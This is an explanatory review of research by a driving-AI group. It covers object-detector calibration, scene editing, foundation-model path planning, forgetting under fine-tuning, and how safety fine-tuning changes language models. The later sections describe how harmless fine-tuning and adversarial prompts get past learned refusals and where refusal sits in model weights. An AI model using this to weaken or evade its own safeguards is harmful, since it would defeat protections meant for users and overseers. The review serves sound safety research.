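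Earlier papers tested detectors on COCO but fitted the post-hoc method, temperature scaling, on a different dataset, Objects365. Kuzucu and colleagues repeated this with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from raw to corrected confidence. Deformable DETR's D-ECE was 12.8% without calibration and 14.2% with isotonic regression fitted on Objects365. Fitting it on held-out COCO images instead reduced the error to 1.3%, compared with 8.7% for Cal-DETR, the best train-time method.

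Earlier papers had also trained the baseline poorly. On Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes with about 3,000 training images, they trained detectors for the same number of epochs as on COCO, which is about 40 times larger. With these settings, Deformable DETR had a D-ECE of 13.8% and Cal-DETR 8.4%. Kuzucu and colleagues trained both four times longer and on larger images, and the errors fell to 2.9% and 4.0%. Deformable DETR was now better calibrated and more accurate than Cal-DETR, which uses the special loss.

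Researchers had usually measured calibration only on boxes with a confidence above 0.3. Cal-DETR beat temperature scaling at that cut-off, but temperature scaling was clearly better at every other cut-off the group tried.

The study also revised LaECE, the group's measure from 2023. In LaECE, the ideal confidence for any box with an IoU below 0.5 is zero, even if the IoU is 0.48. The new version, LaECE₀, drops this cut-off and compares the average confidence in each bin with the average IoU. The table shows LaECE₀ for Deformable DETR without calibration, for Cal-DETR, and for Deformable DETR with isotonic regression fitted on held-out images from the original dataset.

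| Test images | No calibration | Cal-DETR | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7% | 11.6% | 7.7% |
| COCO, corrupted | 14.6% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| Obj45K (natural shift) | 16.4% | 18.8% | 17.2% |
| Cityscapes | 20.3% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Cityscapes, corrupted | 21.4% | 23.0% | 16.4% |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Isotonic regression did best everywhere except on Obj45K, the 45,000 everyday photographs from the 2023 benchmark, where it was slightly worse than no calibration. Kuzucu and colleagues call this an expected drawback of post-hoc methods under a large shift. The average gap between each box's confidence and its IoU, another of their measures, still improved on Obj45K, from 35.8% to 33.3%.

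Plain temperature scaling barely changed the error on Cityscapes. Fitting a separate temperature for each class, and only on boxes above a confidence threshold, reduced it to 12.7%. Platt scaling, which also fits a number that shifts the scores up or down, reduced it to 9.6%. Earlier papers had therefore compared their methods with a weak form of post-hoc calibration.

Still, a low error on one measure does not guarantee a low error on another, so an engineer has to decide what the confidence should mean before calibrating a detector. The isotonic regression that cut D-ECE on COCO to 1.3% raised the original LaECE from 13.2% to 15.7%, because it had learned to predict whether a box was correct and not how well it fitted the object.

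### The case for calibrating during training

*Cal-DETR* (2023) reports better calibration than earlier train-time methods on both familiar and shifted images, with equal or better detection. The Cal-DETR team does not appear to have published a reply to the 2024 study. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which concerns detecting tiny figures in infrared drone images, makes a practical argument for train-time methods. It points out that a detector calibrated during training needs no extra step in use, whereas a post-hoc method adds a step that engineers must refit whenever the confidence threshold or the conditions change.

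The need to refit is a serious objection, and the jump from 1.3% to 14.2% in the 2024 study supports it. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that recalibrating is difficult without labelled data from the new conditions. But training for calibration did not solve the problem, since Cal-DETR had the highest error of the three on Obj45K.

In an independent test from RWTH Aachen University, *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) studied two detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around road users. One used cameras and the other used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. On familiar scenes, the camera detector had a D-ECE of 8.6% without calibration, 9.3% with Cal-DETR's method and 3.0% with isotonic regression fitted separately for each class. This supports the 2024 result, though the train-time methods were at a disadvantage because they were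 designed for flat images.

The Aachen group then tested the detectors under ten kinds of camera and lidar corruption. The camera detector's error rose to 13.0% without calibration and 7.4% with class-wise isotonic regression. When the researchers fitted one function for all classes, the error was 12.0%, hardly better than no calibration. They also fitted calibrators on scenes from Boston and tested them in Singapore, where isotonic regression cut the error from 10.1% to 5.1%. Post-hoc calibration can thus still help under some realistic shifts, although it corrects less than it does on familiar data.

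Their own method tries to detect the shift as it happens. A second model learns what the detector's internal features look like for correctly detected training objects, and the calibrator uses how unusual each new object's features are. This reduced the error further in Singapore, to 3.6%, but under corruption it fell only from 7.4% to 7.2%. The second model added about 9 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics chip, or 0.6 milliseconds in a simpler version that was nearly as good.

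Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, raise a more basic objection. Measures such as D-ECE and LaECE average over predictions, so they ignore objects that the detector misses entirely, although a missed pedestrian is the worst case for a car. A detector could get a low calibration error by discarding nearly all its boxes. They propose averaging over the real objects instead. The objection has less force against the 2024 study, which reports calibration together with an accuracy score that penalises missed objects, but it applies to anyone who quotes the calibration error alone.

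### Calibration as a way to combine detectors

Calibration can also improve accuracy when an engineer combines several detectors. Suppose two detectors are each right 60% of the time, but one reports a confidence of 0.9 and the other 0.6. If the system keeps the more confident of two overlapping boxes, it always keeps the overconfident detector's box, and the other detector adds little. In *MoCaE*, Oksuz, Kuzucu and colleagues (2023) calibrate each detector before merging the boxes, and report gains of up to about 2.5 points of AP on COCO.

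The gain was smaller for the strongest models. In the 2024 study, two leading detectors each had an AP of 64.5 on COCO, and their calibrated combination reached 65.0. Running two large detectors also takes more computing time, which is scarce in a car. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) also combines detectors but trains a separate component to set each detector's weight.

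### Inserting objects into test scenes

All of these tests need suitable images, but dangerous situations are rare and expensive to record. In *MObI*, a project by Dokania and others at Five AI, Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to create such scenes by editing real ones. Their system takes one photograph of an object and a three-dimensional box that marks where it should go. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, then draws the object into both the camera image and the lidar scan. Editing both together matters because many driving systems combine the two sensors, and a pedestrian who appears in only one would make a poor test.

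To check whether generated objects appeared in the right place, the researchers replaced 372 cars and pedestrians in recorded scenes with generated versions. An existing detector that had never been trained on such images had an average precision for cars of 0.878 on the edited scenes, compared with 0.885 on the originals. This score is not very sensitive, because only one object per scene had changed. On the replaced cars, the average position error doubled from about 0.15 to 0.30 metres, and the error in their direction rose from about 1 to 9 degrees. A test engineer therefore could not be sure whether a small mistake came from the detector or from the generated car.

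MObI can put familiar objects in new places, but it can't yet reliably supply the unfamiliar objects that an OOD test requires. Given a picture of a horse, it drew a brown car, because its training had covered only cars and pedestrians. It can also fail when an object is placed somewhere implausible, such as a truck on a pavement.

### From detecting objects to planning a path

Detection is only one step in driving. A newer approach uses a foundation model to go from sensor data directly to a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. *Foundation Models for Trajectory Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Oksuz, Buburuzan, Dokania and two colleagues, reviews 37 such methods. In 22 of them the foundation model plans the path itself, and in the other 15 it guides a separate planner. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the review in 2026.

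Slow decision-making is a major obstacle. The review puts the usual requirement at 10 to 30 decisions per second. Orion, a model with more than 7 billion parameters, made 0.8 per second on a data-centre chip. The much smaller SimLingo made 3.6, but only 0.8 when it wrote out its reasoning first. At 0.8 decisions per second, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 17 metres between decisions.

Fine-tuning a model for driving can also damage its existing knowledge. The reviewers showed the model underlying SimLingo a picture of cows crossing a road and asked whether it was safe to drive. The model described the cows and advised letting them pass. After fine-tuning for driving, it answered "No, the current route is not too busy" and didn't mention the cows. This is a single example, and the reviewers call for a thorough analysis.

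It is also hard to tell which design choices help. SimLingo scored above 85 on a simulated driving test and Orion scored 77.7, but SimLingo was trained on more than 200 hours of video and Orion on about seven. All the reviewed models that can follow a passenger's spoken or written instructions were trained and tested only in a simulator.

Calibration matters for some of these designs, although the review doesn't list it as an open problem. FasionAD++, for example, uses its slow foundation model only when the uncertainty of its faster driving model passes a threshold. If the faster model is wrong but its uncertainty is low, the system won't use the foundation model.

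The benchmark, the calibration study, MObI and the planning review use datasets, simulations and published methods. None reports a road trial or use of its methods in a Five AI or Bosch product. The planning review comes from the Bosch unit that develops driver-assistance systems, so the research was done close to product development, but that alone does not show that any Bosch car uses it.

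## Experiments on fine-tuning and language model safety

Engineers usually adapt a foundation model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning an image model affects everything else it has learned. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2024. In a second study, also from 2024, Dokania and others studied the safety fine-tuning of language models.

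### What fine-tuning erases

Most of the forgetting experiments used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with text descriptions from the web. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features. To find out what these features still contain, the researchers froze the encoder and trained only a simple linear classifier on top, known as a linear probe. Their measure of forgetting is

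Δ_LP = probe accuracy after fine-tuning − probe accuracy before it,

on a dataset that played no part in the fine-tuning. If the probe classified 90% of traffic signs correctly before the encoder was fine-tuned on satellite images and 84% afterwards, Δ_LP is −6 points.

CLIP can also classify images without extra training by comparing an image's features with those of the class names. The researchers chose not to use this as their measure because fine-tuning only the image encoder can misalign its features with the text encoder's, so accuracy may fall even though the image encoder still separates the classes well.

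Dokania and his colleagues tested six common fine-tuning methods on ten image datasets, and all six caused forgetting. The forgetting was worst after training on digits. Standard fine-tuning on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, lowered probe accuracy on the other datasets by an average of 11.1 points.

Two of the six methods add a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. They generally forgot less than the others but often learned the new task less well. Mukhoti and colleagues reasoned that distance between weights is a poor guide to behaviour, since two very different sets of weights can compute nearly the same thing. Their own method, LDIFS, penalises changes in the features instead:

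L = cross-entropy + λ × (average squared distance between old and new features)

The features come from several depths of the network because preserving only the last layer's features worked much worse. The method compares the two models only on the fine-tuning images, so it needs no extra data. Even so, the features of other kinds of images also stayed close to their original values.

In the table, each cell gives the accuracy on the new task, then the average change on other datasets in percentage points.

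| Fine-tuned on | Standard | Weight penalty | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.3% / −11.1 | 96.5% / −2.1 | 97.0% / −0.3 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.7% / −8.8 | 99.2% / +1.5 | 99.5% / +2.6 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.5% / −5.9 | 95.0% / +1.2 | 97.8% / +1.3 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98.8% / −5.7 | 98.2% / −0.9 | 98.2% / +1.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 83.5% / −1.6 | 83.9% / +0.5 | 85.3% / −0.2 |
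| ImageNet | 82.0% / −1.3 | 80.8% / −0.1 | 82.2% / +0.4 |

The penalties account for only part of the improvement, because the runs in the last two columns also started from a classifier that the researchers had already fitted to the new task. On SVHN, this step alone reduced the loss from 11.1 to 8.7 points. LDIFS had the best average on other datasets in eight of the ten cases.

LDIFS also reduced forgetting when the researchers fine-tuned one model on house numbers, then CIFAR-10, then aerial images. After all three tasks, accuracy on house numbers was 7.1 points below its earlier peak with standard fine-tuning and 0.4 points below with LDIFS. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones in the same family, but all of them forgot something with standard fine-tuning.

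A linear probe can only show whether a model still separates the classes in a chosen dataset, and nobody can list everything that CLIP learned before fine-tuning. The paper acknowledges that preserving the original model's behaviour also preserves its biases and other undesirable behaviour.

### An artificial language for safe and unsafe requests

Fine-tuning can make a language model stop refusing harmful requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which training on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, and suggests that safety training may be inherently brittle. Understanding why it might be brittle requires knowing what safety training changes inside the model, which Jain, Lubana and colleagues, including Dokania, examined in the NeurIPS paper *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024).

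The experiments started from the premise that a request's safety depends on the combination of the task and its object. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and a request for the history of bombs are both harmless. A model that reacted to single words would misjudge some of these requests.

The researchers built an artificial language with this property. Each request contains two task symbols and a string of 15 to 25 text symbols. Each task symbol stands for a fixed substitution, as in a simple cipher, and the correct answer is the string after both substitutions. A grammar generates the text by randomly expanding symbols down a six-level tree of rules. At the third level, the researchers divided the branches into mostly safe and mostly unsafe ones. Safety training used ten task symbols. Two were safe with any text, two were unsafe with any text, and the other six were safe with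 text from one kind of branch and unsafe with text from the other. The model had to learn to answer unsafe requests with only a "null" symbol, which represents a chatbot's stock refusal.

The model had about three million parameters, and the smallest Llama model in the study had over 2,000 times as many. It first learned the grammar and how to follow instructions. The researchers then compared three methods of safety fine-tuning. Below, ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the model's cross-entropies on the preferred and rejected responses. The preferred response is the refusal for an unsafe request and the answer for a safe one.

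- Supervised safety fine-tuning minimises ℓ₊, so the model learns from good responses only.
- Unlearning minimises ℓ₊ − γℓ₋, which also makes the rejected response less likely.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both responses too, but compares the model with a frozen copy from before safety training. It rewards the model for making the preferred response more likely than the copy does, and the rejected one less likely.

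All three worked on ordinary requests. The models scored at least 99.6% on refusing unsafe requests and at least 98.6% on carrying out safe ones.

### How the model separates unsafe requests

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes for an input. At each layer, Jain and colleagues calculated the mean activation for safe requests, μ_S, and for unsafe ones, μ_U. They then measured where each request's activation a lay between the two:

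τ = ‖a − μ_U‖ − ‖a − μ_S‖

τ is an activation's distance from the unsafe mean minus its distance from the safe mean, so it is positive when the activation is closer to the safe mean. For example, if the safe mean is (0, 0) and the unsafe mean is (3, 0), an activation at (0, 4) is 5 from the unsafe mean and 4 from the safe mean, so τ = 1. An activation at (3, 4) is 4 from the unsafe mean and 5 from the safe mean, so τ = −1.

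After safety fine-tuning, safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning pushed the clusters further apart than supervised training did. The gap in τ grew with safety training, and a standard clustering algorithm with no access to the labels could also separate the groups in the deeper layers. These results are stronger evidence of clustering than a small gap in τ alone, because any two labelled groups will have slightly different means.

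The unsafe cluster also changed shape. In the small model trained with DPO, one direction came to account for about 62% of the spread of the unsafe activations, compared with 12% for the safe ones. The model's output also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe requests and more sensitive to changes in safe ones. The lower sensitivity to unsafe requests makes sense because the model now gives them all the same answer.

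To find the cause, Jain and colleagues examined the model's weights. Each block of a transformer has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The researchers subtracted an MLP's first weight matrix before safety fine-tuning from the same matrix afterward. The difference, ΔW, maps input directions that are common in unsafe requests to output directions that the old weights could barely produce.

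A two-dimensional example shows how this works:

W = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and ΔW = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

The old matrix W copies the first number of its input and sets the second to zero, so it maps both (1, 0) and (1, 1) to (1, 0). If the first input is a safe request and the second an unsafe one, later layers cannot use this output to distinguish them. ΔW copies only the second number, into the second position, so the new matrix W + ΔW still maps the safe request to (1, 0) but maps the unsafe one to (1, 1).

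This separation was only approximate in the trained models. The directions that ΔW wrote to were nearly perpendicular to those of the old weights, much more so than after ordinary fine-tuning, and ΔW had almost no effect on safe requests. Adversarial prompts fail to trigger the learned change because the model represents them much like safe requests.

The researchers also tested the explanation by changing the weights directly. They replaced W with W + αΔW, where α = 0 gives the old model and α = 1 gives the safety-trained one. Raising α moved the clusters apart. Supervised training was the weakest of the three methods, but with α above 1, its model refused unsafe requests more reliably and still carried out safe ones.

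### The check on Llama

The group then looked for the same pattern in two open-weight models from Meta, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They wrote about 50 requests by hand, each with a task and an object, and used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe requests. The activations of safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters in the chat versions of both models, but not in the pretrained Llama-2. In Llama-2, the weight change also produced outputs mostly in directions that the old weights could not produce, and activations shifted more for unsafe requests than for safe ones.

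This is weaker evidence than the small model provides. Pretrained and chat models differ in more than safety training, since a chat model has also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Jain and colleagues note that Meta had released no Llama-2 with instruction training alone, which hindered their analysis. General chat training should affect both kinds of request, so the larger shift for unsafe ones is still some evidence that safety training has an effect. But in the paper's printed examples, most of the unsafe tasks use words such as "steal" and "poison", and the safe ones use words such as "write" and "teach". Llama could have separated many of these requests by vocabulary alone, which the artificial language was designed to prevent.

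### Is there a separate safety direction?

Later work supports the idea that safety training makes a small, concentrated change. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues avoided the problem with the Llama comparison by giving further safety training to a Llama 3.1 model that could already follow instructions. They found that one dominant direction of change in the activations predicted whether the model would refuse. Several smaller directions represented other recognisable features of a request, and some of these strengthened or weakened the dominant one. A single direction therefore accounts for a large part of refusal, but not all of it.

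Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, trained Llama-2-7B with DPO and then rebuilt it with only the six strongest directions of change in each weight matrix. The rebuilt model's safety score was within one percentage point of the full version's. But the protection was fragile, and after further training on Dolly, a harmless collection of instructions, the model complied with 52% of harmful test requests. When the researchers first moved the weights further along the six directions, much as Jain and colleagues had done with α above 1, the model complied with only 7%.

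Perin and colleagues conclude that later fine-tuning erodes the safety directions, because the share of the total weight change that lies in those directions fell each time. But this share would also fall if the new training only added changes in other directions. Consistent with this, *AsFT* (2025) found that in Llama-2-7B the weight change from harmful training was almost perpendicular to the one from alignment, which suggests that harmful training does not simply reverse safety training.

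The strongest challenge comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They tested five Llama and Qwen models to see whether the main directions in which alignment changes a model's weights are specific to safety. When they restricted later training to those directions, mathematics training improved mathematical ability more than it did along random directions, but harmful training also made the model more harmful. When they mixed 20% harmful examples into mathematics training and removed the alignment directions from the result, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Any training therefore seems to have a large effect along these directions. The weight results held when they used only DPO for safety training.

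This weakens the case for defences that try to keep a "safety subspace" fixed. It challenges the 2024 account less, because that account concerns which inputs ΔW responds to, not whether other training can use the same directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping directions. This is compatible with the prompts forming separate clusters. For example, points near (3, 1) are easy to tell apart from points near (1, 3), but describing either group requires both axes, so the groups would score as similar on a measure of shared directions.

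### Attention and MLP layers

The 2024 study focused on MLPs, so it could have missed changes in attention. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) argues that safety depends too heavily on a small set of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. It proposes a training method that spreads safety behaviour across more heads.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, examined the attention and MLP layers of 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each layer, they measured how well a linear probe could tell harmful from harmless prompts, and how much the layer shifted the model towards words of refusal. Attention layers carried the clearer signal of harm, particularly early in the network, and MLPs were mainly responsible for turning that signal into a refusal.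 After instruction tuning, the MLPs' contribution to refusal rose in all 18 pairs, while that of attention rose in 12. The median share of the MLPs' positive contribution that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

These results support the decision to look at late MLPs, but they also show that the base models could already distinguish harmful prompts and that training did not consistently make them better at it. This seems at odds with the finding that pretrained Llama-2 formed no clusters. The results probably differ because a probe can pick out one small but informative direction, while τ measures distance over all directions at once and can miss it. Safety training may then amplify a distinction the model had already learned and connect it to a refusal.

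Weng and colleagues also changed the output of early attention layers and found that this shifted the later tendency to refuse. Restoring the original MLP outputs in later layers removed much of the shift, which is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation. Still, most of their comparisons share the weakness of the Llama check, because instruction-tuned models differ from base models in more than safety.

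### A language model with more readable neurons

All these studies had to extract directions from the network mathematically, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, including Dokania, tried to build a language model whose neurons do this less.

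The researchers first trained small models on written records of chess games, so that they could compare neurons with known board positions. Neurons matched facts about the board more closely in models that had more neurons per layer and fewer active at a time. A mixture of experts already has this structure, because a router sends each word or character to only a few of its several small MLPs, the experts. The researchers modified this design to use an activation function that sets negative values to exactly zero and a router that favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

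With the same number of active parameters, MoE-X scored 0.84 on reconstructing the chess board from its neurons, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model and 0.73 for a standard mixture of experts. All three predicted the next character about equally well. MoE-X's activation function alone raised the standard mixture's score to 0.83, so the new router added little.

On ordinary text, the small version of MoE-X predicted words better than the small GPT-2 model, but it used 180 million active parameters compared with GPT-2's 124 million. A standard mixture-of-experts model of the same size as MoE-X did slightly better than it on three of four text collections. The paper doesn't test refusals or safety training. More readable neurons might make a change such as ΔW easier to find, but nobody has shown this with MoE-X.

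### From vision to language models

Neither the forgetting study nor the safety study explains why researchers at a driving company took up language model safety, but both share co-authors with earlier work on reliability. Jain worked on the safety study as an intern in Five AI's Oxford team. Three of its co-authors, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, had written the 2023 benchmark for object detectors, and two others, Sanyal and Torr, had worked on focal loss. In *Publications*, Mukhoti lists the focal loss paper, the work on harder OOD tests and the forgetting study, all with Torr and Dokania.

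The safety study also reuses some earlier tools. It examines how a model responds to requests unlike those in its safety training, which is again the problem of distribution shift. It also measures sensitivity separately for each input, citing a 2019 paper led by Sanyal for this approach.

It is reasonable to guess that the group saw unsafe answers as another way for a network to fail outside its training conditions, though no statement from the group confirms this. Dokania had already called the reliability of large language models an open problem in his 2023 slides. The forgetting study also suggested future work on language models, but only on forgetting.

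The safety study did not lead to a long series of similar papers. ML Anthology lists three papers by Dokania from 2025 and 2026. Two are about driving, and the third is the mixture-of-experts paper, which lists Oxford as Dokania's only affiliation.
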